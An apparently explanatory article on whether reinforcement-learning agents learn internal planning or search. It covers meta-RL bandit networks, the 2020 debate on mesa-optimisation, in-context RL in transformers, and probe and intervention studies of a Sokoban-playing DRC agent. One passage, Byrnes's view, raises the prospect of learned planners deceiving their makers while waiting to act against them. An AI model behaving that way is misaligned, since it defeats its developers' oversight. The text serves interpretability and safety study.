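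The DeepMind group later examined the units in a similar network. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex the way the slow algorithm trains the network. The activity of some units reflected the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice. In a task where the payout probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, about 37% of units tracked the volatility, and the network learned faster in volatile periods, as people do. Its learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

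This is better evidence than behaviour alone that the network runs its own learning procedure, with its own settings. But the table, the reflex and the look-ahead all need to keep track of past results, so units that do this could belong to any of them. Evidence of search would be activity that represents a pull the agent is considering but has not made, together with an estimate of what would follow.

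### The 2020 dispute

In 2020 Adam Scholl published notes on the 2018 paper and on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick recalled that the second learning algorithm had appeared without anyone designing it. It seemed to need only a system with memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm to train its weights, and a series of related tasks. This alarmed Scholl because the networks looked to him like a fairly clear case of mesa-optimisation, and if such general conditions were enough to produce it, many future systems would probably have it too.

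Rohin Shah replied that anyone who knew the basics of reinforcement learning should have expected training on bandits to produce a policy that explores and then settles on the best arm. The agent can't see which arm is best and has to infer it from past rewards, so any good policy must base its choices on those rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Shah therefore thought the result was almost no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

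The technical literature supports Shah's description. Duan and colleagues had noted that their set-up amounts to a single problem in which the current task is hidden from the agent. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes the same training both as learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm and as ordinary model-free learning with a hidden task. Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning happened in its activations, but objected to treating this as news about mesa-optimisation.

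Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, had already made a similar point with an example. In one of the DeepMind experiments, an agent chose repeatedly between two images, one of which always brought a reward. Wichers suggested that nine times out of ten the agent might simply pick the image that had recently brought the most reward, and otherwise choose at random. An agent following this policy adapts to new images without considering possible actions or scoring them against an objective.

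Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thought that this understated what the networks were doing. To him, their internal activity and near-optimal play suggested something closer to Bayesian inference, in which the network keeps exactly the information about its history that it needs to choose well. In the bandit above, this information is the four counts of wins and losses. *Meta-learned models of cognition* cites several results showing that this kind of training can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

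This makes the networks more impressive, but it doesn't mean they search. Gwern quoted a description of the process as compiling a learning strategy in advance and loading it into an agent. On this view, the agent updates its counts and applies a strategy mostly worked out during training, so it can play almost perfectly without looking ahead. Near-optimal play is good evidence that a network tracks the correct beliefs, but much weaker evidence about how it uses them to choose an action.

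Scholl was not fully convinced, and pointed to the two-step task as a test designed to detect look-ahead. The point was reasonable, but the suspicion stated in the 2016 paper about its own network greatly weakens it. Scholl also argued that if the prefrontal cortex is a system of this kind, and people use it to plan, then larger networks trained in the same way might come to plan as well. This argument relies on a theory of the prefrontal cortex that the DeepMind group supported with simulations, and assumes that the resemblance between the cortex and these networks extends to planning.

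Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper had named these experiments as the closest existing research to mesa-optimisation, largely sided with Shah. Hubinger said the results were not new and were not really evidence about mesa-optimisation, because they were not evidence about the models' internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. But Hubinger's two positions are compatible, because training across many tasks may be the most promising way to produce a mesa-optimiser even if nobody has shown that it has produced one.

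A commenter called Vaniver asked whether an agent in a new situation learns something new, or only works out which of its training situations it is in and responds as it did then. Vaniver called the second possibility "location". This distinction matters more for safety than whether the agent is labelled a mesa-optimiser. If a system is safe only because it lacks some ability, it could become unsafe by learning that ability after deployment. Vaniver warned that location would not be fully reassuring either, since people might misjudge which situations the system treats as alike.

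### How common is learned learning?

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that the conditions for learning within an episode are close to the default in reinforcement learning. Sharkey listed four conditions: the agent's observations must correlate with reward, they must correlate with its own past actions, it must have a memory that lasts from step to step, and it must train on a distribution of tasks.

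Most environments satisfy the first two conditions, since agents usually see both their surroundings and what their actions change. Many capable agents have memory, and an agent without memory can still leave marks in its environment and read them later. Sharkey pointed out that a single maze can meet the last condition, because it is already a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random squares. The same is true if the agent's memory starts in a random state, or if its moves are partly random and it reaches the same square by different paths.

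Sharkey admitted that this last point was somewhat pedantic, and it does stretch the idea of a task. Training rewards learning within an episode only when a useful fact is hidden at first and the agent can discover it. An agent that starts from a random square but can see the whole maze has no such fact to discover. Wang and colleagues described a navigation task in which the goal moved to a new place each episode. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to reach it the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, never got faster. The real world has many hidden but discoverable facts, so Sharkey's conclusion is plausible for capable agents with memory, even if the four conditions don't guarantee it.

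Sharkey did not think that learning within an episode was dangerous in itself. The worry was that it would lead to planning, and the main argument for this drew on work by Ortega and colleagues from 2019. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done in the task so far, and let $\psi$ stand for the hidden facts that define the task, such as where the exit is. According to Sharkey, training pushes the policy towards

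$$\pi(a\mid h_t)\approx\int p(a_t^*=a\mid\psi,h_t)\;p(\psi\mid h_t)\,d\psi$$

The first factor is the probability that $a$ is the best action if a given task is the real one. The second is the probability of that task given the history. If the agent's history makes it 70% likely that the exit is to the north and 30% likely that it is to the east, the policy goes north with probability 0.7.

A network can't go through every possible $\psi$. Sharkey suggested that it might pick a few likely ones, work out the best action for each, perhaps by predicting the consequences of different actions, and weigh up the results. This would look a lot like planning.

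However, the formula gives the wrong answer for the two-armed bandit. An agent that knew both payout probabilities would pull the better arm, and given the results so far, A and B are equally likely to be the better one. The formula therefore gives each arm a probability of one half, although pulling B is worth more. It averages over cases in which the agent already knows the hidden facts, so it leaves out the value of discovering them. Following this formula in a bandit is Thompson sampling. The RL² network was evidently doing something else, since it scored 84.9 with 50 arms and 100 pulls, while Thompson sampling scored 64.5.

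The strategy that maximises total reward takes account of what the agent will find out, and calculating it exactly requires looking ahead, as in the two-pull example. This supports Sharkey's case a little. But a network can approximate the result of a calculation without carrying out its steps, as the reflex did. Sharkey acknowledged that agents might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once, and called the evidence for learned planning weak.

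Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that such planning would matter much. Byrnes expected people to write planning into the code of powerful future systems. Agents without built-in planning might develop some in training, but Byrnes guessed that they would not become capable enough to deceive their makers while waiting for a chance to act against them. If a system with built-in planning created another planner with the wrong goal, it would be making the same kind of mistake as a person who builds a misaligned AI, and its makers might be able to teach it to be careful. Byrnes admitted having no proof, and noted that evolution had produced humans even though it has no built-in planner.

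Sharkey leaned the other way, because methods that learn using large amounts of computation have often overtaken hand-written ones, and learned planning might overtake hand-written planning too. Sharkey also imagined a middle course, in which designers give an agent a structure that makes planning easy to learn but don't force it to plan. Their disagreement is mostly about how people will build capable agents, so the bandit experiments are unlikely to settle it.

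### Learning algorithms inside transformers

Recent work mostly replaces the recurrent networks of 2016 with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can take a long record of earlier observations, actions and rewards as its input, so it doesn't need to compress the past into a fixed set of memory units. Researchers call the result in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by how the network is trained.

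Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2023. They recorded ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms learning many tasks over many episodes, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because later actions in the record are better than earlier ones, the transformer must continue the improvement to predict them well. With its weights frozen, it improved at new tasks, including finding invisible goals in places that were not in its training data. It needed fewer attempts than standard algorithms to reach similar performance. It also did nearly as well as ordinary bandit algorithms on bandits that the researchers had designed to defeat strategies suited to its training.

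This is strong evidence of learning within an episode but poor evidence that learning algorithms arise on their own, because the training data recorded a learning algorithm at work. Moeini and colleagues reply that this criticism does not apply to networks trained directly by reinforcement learning, as in *RL²*. That training rewards good actions but does not specify how the network should choose them.

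According to the survey, early agents did well on tasks similar to their training tasks and much less well on others. One hypothesis is that they worked out which training tasks the new one most resembled and acted as if it were one of those. This is what Vaniver meant by location. More recent agents cope with less familiar tasks, and they improve with larger models, longer training and a wider variety of tasks. Moeini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more advanced algorithms inside the networks, but they list the reason for the improvement as an open problem.

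There is at least one case in which researchers identified the algorithm from a transformer's weights. It comes from Jiuqi Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one at DeepMind, and concerns temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating how much reward to expect from each state. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the method changes its estimate $V(s)$ as follows:

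$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a maze square has an estimated value of 0.50, and the agent steps from it to a square valued at 0.90 without getting a reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first square's estimate rises to about 0.539. As the agent repeats such steps, the value of the exit spreads backwards through the maze.

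The researchers proved that a transformer can exactly implement temporal-difference learning as it processes its input, without any change to its weights. They then trained transformers to estimate values across many tasks, and the training produced weights that implement this method. The training algorithm was also temporal-difference learning, so the network learned to run a version of the algorithm that was training it.

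This goes further than the evidence from bandits because it concerns the mechanism. But the network only estimates values and doesn't choose actions, and the analysis used a simplified transformer. Explaining how reinforcement learning produces such algorithms in more realistic networks was still an open problem when Moeini and colleagues published their survey.

### The verdict under each criterion

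The agents of 2016 and their successors clearly meet the learning criterion. They also meet the control criterion within the range of tasks they trained on. The maze agent reached its target in over 99% of small mazes and about 97% of larger ones, where it made less use of its first run.

Whether a network's behaviour looks like optimisation depends on how familiar the task is. The hypothesis that the network is trying to get as much reward as it can from a bandit predicts its play very well when the bandit resembles those in training. But a network trained on linked arms and tested on unrelated ones plays worse than this hypothesis predicts. An observer would predict its play better by supposing that it has a fixed assumption about how the arms are related.

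None of these experiments shows that the agents are mesa-optimisers under the search criterion. They would qualify if scoring each arm and pulling the highest counted as search, but even a reflex may do that. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning end with a layer that assigns numbers to the available actions, so nearly all of them would qualify on that loose reading, and the criterion would be of little use.

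The transformer that learned temporal-difference learning is harder to classify. Gradient descent counts as an optimiser under the 2019 definition, and temporal-difference learning adjusts its estimates in a similar way, so someone could reasonably call this transformer a mesa-optimiser whose objective is to predict rewards accurately. But it would be searching for better estimates, whereas the worry about mesa-optimisers has mostly concerned agents that search for better plans.

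## Testing for planning from behaviour

An experimenter can look for signs of planning in an agent's behaviour without examining its network, but skill at a complicated game is not enough evidence. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five both played extremely well without built-in search. A participant in the 2020 discussions of mesa-optimisers doubted that either agent used its recurrent memory to search internally, but didn't claim to know.

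In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's researchers asked whether their agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They tried to find out by predicting, from the agent's memory, whether a hero would soon help to destroy a given building. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, reported evidence that the agent planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out. This is more informative than a record of wins. But if a habit reliably ends in an attack on a tower, the attack will be predictable well in advance, even if the agent never considered alternatives.

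### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Much of the detailed work on this question has used a far smaller agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure is obvious. The levels in these experiments are ten squares by ten, including the outer wall, and have four boxes. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

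Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and trained it with an ordinary model-free algorithm. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of values for each square, and each layer updates a square's values using those of its neighbours. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move, making nine rounds of updating. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

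Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by what an agent could do. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with a huge variety of new situations, learn from fairly little data, and improve when it had more time to think. The table shows how several networks did on new levels of the easiest kind after a billion training steps.

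| Network | Planning structure built in by designers | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image-processing network | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Layers arranged to spread values across a map | 56% |

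The DRC beat every network with built-in planning structure, but so did two networks that have no memory. A high score on these levels is therefore poor evidence of planning. The researchers also made a medium set of levels that a small DRC failed ten times with its memory wiped at every step. Most of the later tests use these medium levels.

### Thinking steps

An experimenter can test whether an agent benefits from time to think by making it stand still at the start of a level while its network keeps processing the same picture. An agent that only maps each picture to a move would gain nothing. Guez and colleagues tried up to ten of these thinking steps, and the DRC solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network showed no such improvement.

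Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper with several of the same authors, gives the same figure but attributes it to showing the network the first observation ten times. Six seems to be correct, because the 2024 paper breaks down the results at six steps. With them, the agent newly solved 6.87% of all levels and newly failed 2.23%, a net gain of 4.64 points, from about 76.6% to 81.3%.

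More thinking time did not always help, and the success rate was slightly lower at 16 steps than at six. The agent solved one larger puzzle with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another. A conventional search doesn't normally get worse when it runs for longer. This agent, however, was trained without a waiting move, so a long wait may have put its memory into an unfamiliar state.

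The gain from extra thinking steps might not come from planning. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' blog post about their work, asked whether the steps simply let the network extract more complex features from the picture, as a deeper network would. For example, a signal that passes between neighbouring squares can travel about nine squares per move, and a box's route may be much longer. Thinking steps would then help by giving the signal time to arrive, even if the network never compares two routes.

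Taufeeque and colleagues replied that the DRC has a shortcut that sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so distance should matter less. They also pointed out that the ResNet takes in a much larger area in a single pass and still plays worse. They rightly considered this comparison weak evidence, since the two networks differ in many other ways.

A better test would use levels with equally long solutions but different numbers of plausible wrong turns. A spreading signal takes longer on longer routes, while a search usually takes longer when there are more alternatives to examine. In the 2024 paper, thinking steps helped most on levels with long optimal solutions, but the number of steps a level needed did not track the number of positions an A\* search had to expand to solve it.

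A spreading signal would be expected to produce roughly this result, but the result doesn't rule out search. The number of positions A\* expands depends on the heuristic it uses to judge which ones are promising. Here that heuristic was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on different heuristics. A network that explored many routes at once might also take no longer when there were more of them.

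### Pacing

If thinking time is useful, a planner might learn to take it without being forced. The DRC sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Every step reduces its reward, so training should have removed this habit unless it brought some benefit.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable. When the researchers forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent stand still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made exactly the moves it would have made after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of the median solution to an easy level.

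These cycles could still have been a flaw that more training would remove. But the ResNet had the same amount of training and almost never goes in cycles. It has no memory, so a cycle would leave it stuck. Training can evidently remove cycles when they do enough harm.

The researchers then retrained the DRC with a waiting move. Each step the agent moved carried a penalty of 0.1, and each step it waited carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, while the total time it spent waiting or going in cycles stayed about the same. Accidental cycles would not turn into waiting when that penalty shrank, so most of the cycles probably do serve to gain time. The exceptions include the cycles the agent makes until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable, which the researchers left out of the comparison.

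A rough calculation shows why the agent doesn't pause on every level. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward of 10 is worth about 4.0 at the start if it arrives at step 30, and 3.3 if it arrives six steps later. Ignoring the other rewards and penalties, a six-step pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. Across all medium levels, the rise was too small, from 76.6% to 81.3%. An agent will get more reward if it pauses only on levels where acting immediately is likely to fail.

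Selective pausing could come from a simple rule rather than a decision to stop and think. A network that pushes a box only when one move clearly stands out, and otherwise wanders, would pace early in difficult levels, stop pacing after a forced wait, and switch to waiting when waiting had little downside. The experiments are good evidence that the agent uses the extra computation, but they don't show whether it uses that computation to compare plans.

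### Larger and altered puzzles

An agent that has learned a general planning procedure should keep working when the puzzle changes, while one that has memorised patterns should fail. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with seven. Its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the small DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. When trained on only 10,000 levels, the larger network solved 6.5% fewer new levels than familiar ones, while the small one solved 33.5% fewer.

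The DRC's final layers accept only a ten-by-ten grid, so to test the agent on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small module that reads the likely next move from every square's memory and combines the results. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training size in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The new module predicted the original agent's move only 77.9% of the time on medium levels, so it may have caused some of the failures.

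Success on larger boards is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because simple local rules can also work at any size. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a recurrent network trained on nine-by-nine mazes and run on a 33-by-33 maze. The network appeared to mark squares with walls on three sides as dead ends and spread the marks back along each corridor to the next junction. Once all but one of the paths at a junction had filled, the marks could spread further. The squares left unmarked formed the route.

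This network never needs to compare routes, because each maze has only one path between any two points. It would also benefit from thinking steps, since the marks need time to spread, so it undermines the thinking-time test as well. Its author considers it technically a learned optimiser, but with too limited a range of goals to be much evidence about more capable systems. Mazes with loops would reveal the rule it uses, because filling in the dead ends would leave two open routes and no way to choose between them.

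Taufeeque and colleagues gave the DRC a Sokoban level with two equally good routes. The DRC took three steps to the right, came back, and went left. An agent that had settled on a plan before moving would not have wasted those steps, but one still working out its plan might have.

The DRC also fails on levels that should be easy for a planner such as an ordinary search program, because they offer so few choices. In these zig-zag levels, which the researchers built, the agent has to push boxes through a long series of lanes. The DRC solved every one up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

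*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes the failure to signals that fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. The agent had therefore learned a procedure that works on longer routes than its training required. This is evidence against memorised patterns, but not against the spreading signal, which would also fade with distance.

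### Tempting moves that fail later

In Sokoban, many pushes earn an immediate reward but make the level impossible to solve. In one medium-difficulty level, the DRC without thinking steps first moved one box a square to the right. It then pushed a second box towards its target, which blocked the way for a third. After six thinking steps, it put the second box on its target first, which left room for the others.

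This was part of a broader pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with six. Without the thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. With them, it placed the first three boxes later but the fourth at about the same time. The agent seems to be greedy by default and less so when it has time to think. The researchers point out that being greedy can be sensible when every step reduces the reward, even if the agent fails some levels as a result.

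A network could avoid traps without looking ahead by learning which arrangements of walls and boxes tend to go wrong, as human players learn not to push boxes into corners. It might need several rounds of processing to recognise the more complicated arrangements, so this ability would also improve with thinking time. A good way to rule out this explanation would be to use pairs of levels that look the same around the tempting box and differ only far away, so that the same push is safe in one level and makes the other unsolvable. An agent that predicted the consequences would push only in the first. If it also made this distinction with unfamiliar kinds of trap, recognising learned arrangements would be a poor explanation.

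The DRC's known mistakes suggest that it would not pass every such test. In one training level, it puts a box on a target, removes that box to make room for another, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. Comparing complete solutions would show that each box needs its own target. The researchers say such failures are rare. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reports that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes its choice of route for no good reason.

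Taufeeque and colleagues thought the evidence strongly suggested that the network searches, though they could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. Their conclusion is slightly too strong for behavioural evidence alone, because a process that extended routes square by square and delayed moving until one was complete would produce nearly all of these results. Whether such a process counts as search depends on what happens when two routes compete, and the agent's moves show only the route it took. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to follow routes that the agent considered and then dropped.

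## Testing for planning inside the network

To find out whether an agent considered routes it didn't take, researchers have to examine its activations, mostly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. In an intervention, researchers change activations or weights to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

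Thomas Bush and colleagues used both methods in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a DRC agent that plays Sokoban. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them in what it does. The agent doesn't need a separate world model to make these predictions.

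The researchers probed the agent's network for concepts that a plan would need, observed how plans formed and changed, and then altered the plans to see whether the agent followed the altered versions.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues expected the agent to plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on its neighbours. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value can be one of the four directions or "never". The correct values aren't known until the episode ends, so a probe that gets them right early on is predicting the agent's behaviour.

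The probes are linear. For a square with activations $g$, a probe gives each value $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k\cdot g$$

and picks the value with the highest score. Each square has 32 activations per layer, so a probe for five values has only 160 weights and is unlikely to be working out routes by itself. As a check, the researchers trained other probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped a lot when a probe read the board, but barely helped when it read the activations. The network therefore seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

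When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The mistakes were mostly in the paths the agent would walk between pushes, and later steps nearly always corrected them.

### Watching plans change

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from looking at these arrows in levels the researchers designed for the purpose. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced the short one. In another level, the routes for two boxes both led to the left-most target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. A few ticks later, the lower box had a route to a different target.

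The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they built a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go round it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shortcut in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished, in which case it would stop comparing them with new alternatives.

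A more systematic test used a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. A second box stood next to a target at the entrance, and pushing it onto that target brought an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. Across 80 levels for each corridor length, the agent solved at least half of the two-square levels without any thinking steps, but needed three to solve at least half of the 14-square levels. The probes showed a path growing backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the first box changed.

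Thinking time therefore helps in these levels by letting the information that the corridor matters reach the place where the first push happens. A simple spreading signal would help in the same way. Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions, since a route may disappear because the network compared it with a better one or simply because it ran into an obstacle.

### Altering the plan

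The evidence that the plans influence behaviour is much stronger. To make the network represent value $k$ at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector $w_k$ to the activations there, which raises the score for $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. They did this in two sets of 200 levels, each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations. In one set, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and in the other, it could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route.

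Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had set off. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

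| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied between vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Evidently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. When the researchers left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for the agent's path than for box routes. Much of the success in the walking levels had therefore come from closing off the short path.

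A further experiment gives stronger evidence, because it is harder to make an agent play better than to make it play worse. The researchers made 200 levels, similar to the corridor levels, that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. They then edited the activations to represent the agent stepping into the corridor, or the box at the entrance moving out of the way. With this missing part of the plan added, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, just as it did when given time to work that part out.

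The effect of the edits depended on the layer. In the second layer, edits to the agent's path worked well, but edits to the box's route did no better than random ones. In the third layer, the box edits worked much better than the path edits. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and the box's route in the second layer, or on the way to the third, and then revises the box's route.

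### Plans without search

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same kind of agent at about the same time, but they distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say a network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions. A simple model must be able to extract the plan from the network's activations with reasonable accuracy, and changing the activations must change the extracted plan and the agent's actions in the same way. Search also requires the network to choose among several plans, complete or partial, by their predicted value. A delivery driver who has memorised a route has a plan that controls where the van goes, but may never have compared that route with another.

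The probes were tested on the hardest standard levels, where greedy play fails. The probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It predicted about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They also used the probe to check their explanation of pacing, the agent's habit of walking in loops before it pushes anything. At the start of a loop, the probe's F1 score was about 51, compared with 68 at similar points in episodes where the agent wasn't looping. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

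For their interventions, they changed the activations $h$ only as much as necessary to raise the score for a chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's vector for that direction. For box directions they used $\alpha=30$, so if the score for "up" was 12, the edit added 18. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

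The box then moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each point, and at least one worked 82.5% of the time. The 82.5% figure is generous because it allows three attempts, but the 49.3% average is arguably too strict because it counts avoiding a ruinous push as a failure.

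These figures are lower than the best figures from the handcrafted levels, but the task was harder. The handcrafted levels always had a second route that worked, and the edits covered the entire short route. On the hard levels, the researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the activations still represented the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan than the one they had imposed.

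Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. They saw one plan replace another, but did not find two plans represented at the same time or any mechanism for choosing between them. If the network compared plans, it might store an estimate of how good each one was, so they looked for these estimates by training probes to predict the output of the network's critic, which estimates the total reward still to come.

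A probe that read the whole board's activations explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's output. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, depending on the layer, and showed no sign that the network held a separate value for each plan. Averaging each kind of activation over the board worked almost as well as reading all the activations. The researchers think the successful probes were indirectly counting the squares that the agent still had to cross, which nearly determines the remaining reward.

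The failure to find plan values is only weak evidence that the network doesn't search. The network might compare plans by something other than the critic's estimate, such as how close each plan is to completion, and a probe trained on the critic's output could easily miss this.

### How probes mislead

The value probe accounts for 97.7% of the variation, but a count of squares would explain that score, so it is not proof that the network evaluates its plans. A probe finds whatever information predicts its label, and the network may use that information differently from how the label suggests, or not use it at all. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3, yet edits based on it changed the agent's move only 7.1% of the time.

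Finding a plan in a network's activations is also little evidence of how the network made it. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in their ResNet as well, which works out its plan from scratch at every step. A probe could predict the ResNet's box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

The labels also make search harder to detect. They record what the agent eventually did, so when the probe detects a route that the network considered and dropped, it is scored as a mistake. Those mistakes are the most interesting evidence, but some of them may be ordinary decoding errors.

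*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the earlier probes had also picked up activations that merely correlated with the plan. Its researchers identified the individual activations that carry the plan without using probes. Editing those activations redirected boxes 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% at best for the probe. It redirected the agent's own movements 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

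### How the network builds a route

Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels. A strong activation at a square in one of these channels usually means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

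To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

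The researchers then followed the construction of a plan in a 20-by-20 level with a box, a target and a misleading dead end:

1. The weights that process the image detect the box and the target and activate path channels beside them. One chain of activations starts at the box and runs forwards, and another starts at the target and runs backwards.
2. Other weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, copy the activations from square to square. If the plan is to push the box right from one square, the box will be on the next square to the right, so the "right" channel becomes active there too. Another set of kernels does the reverse for the chain from the target.
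3. The backward chain reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so the straight route suppresses the other one.
4. The chain hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall. Walls produce negative activations, which stop the chain.
5. The kernels that extended the route now copy the negative values back along it. The dead end fades as far as the junction.
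6. The turn that had lost at the junction is no longer suppressed. It becomes active, extends, and meets the chain coming from the box.

When the researchers forced the negative values at the second wall to be positive, the dead end did not fade, and the network's route for the box went through the wall. They made the same kind of edit in 512 other levels, at points where part of a route was about to fade next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for later moves and 48.9% of the time in the channels for imminent moves. Negative values have other uses in the channels for imminent moves, which makes the lower figure less of a problem.

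One of these uses is to choose between competing routes. In another level, the box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were visible in the activations at the first tick. On each square, the short-term channel for each direction subtracts from the channels for the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. The network had settled on a route by the second time step. When the researchers deleted the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

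They found similar extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, most of which also had the same pattern of competition. Among other gaps, the account doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, and it may not apply to networks with a different structure.

### Searching among options or revising one plan?

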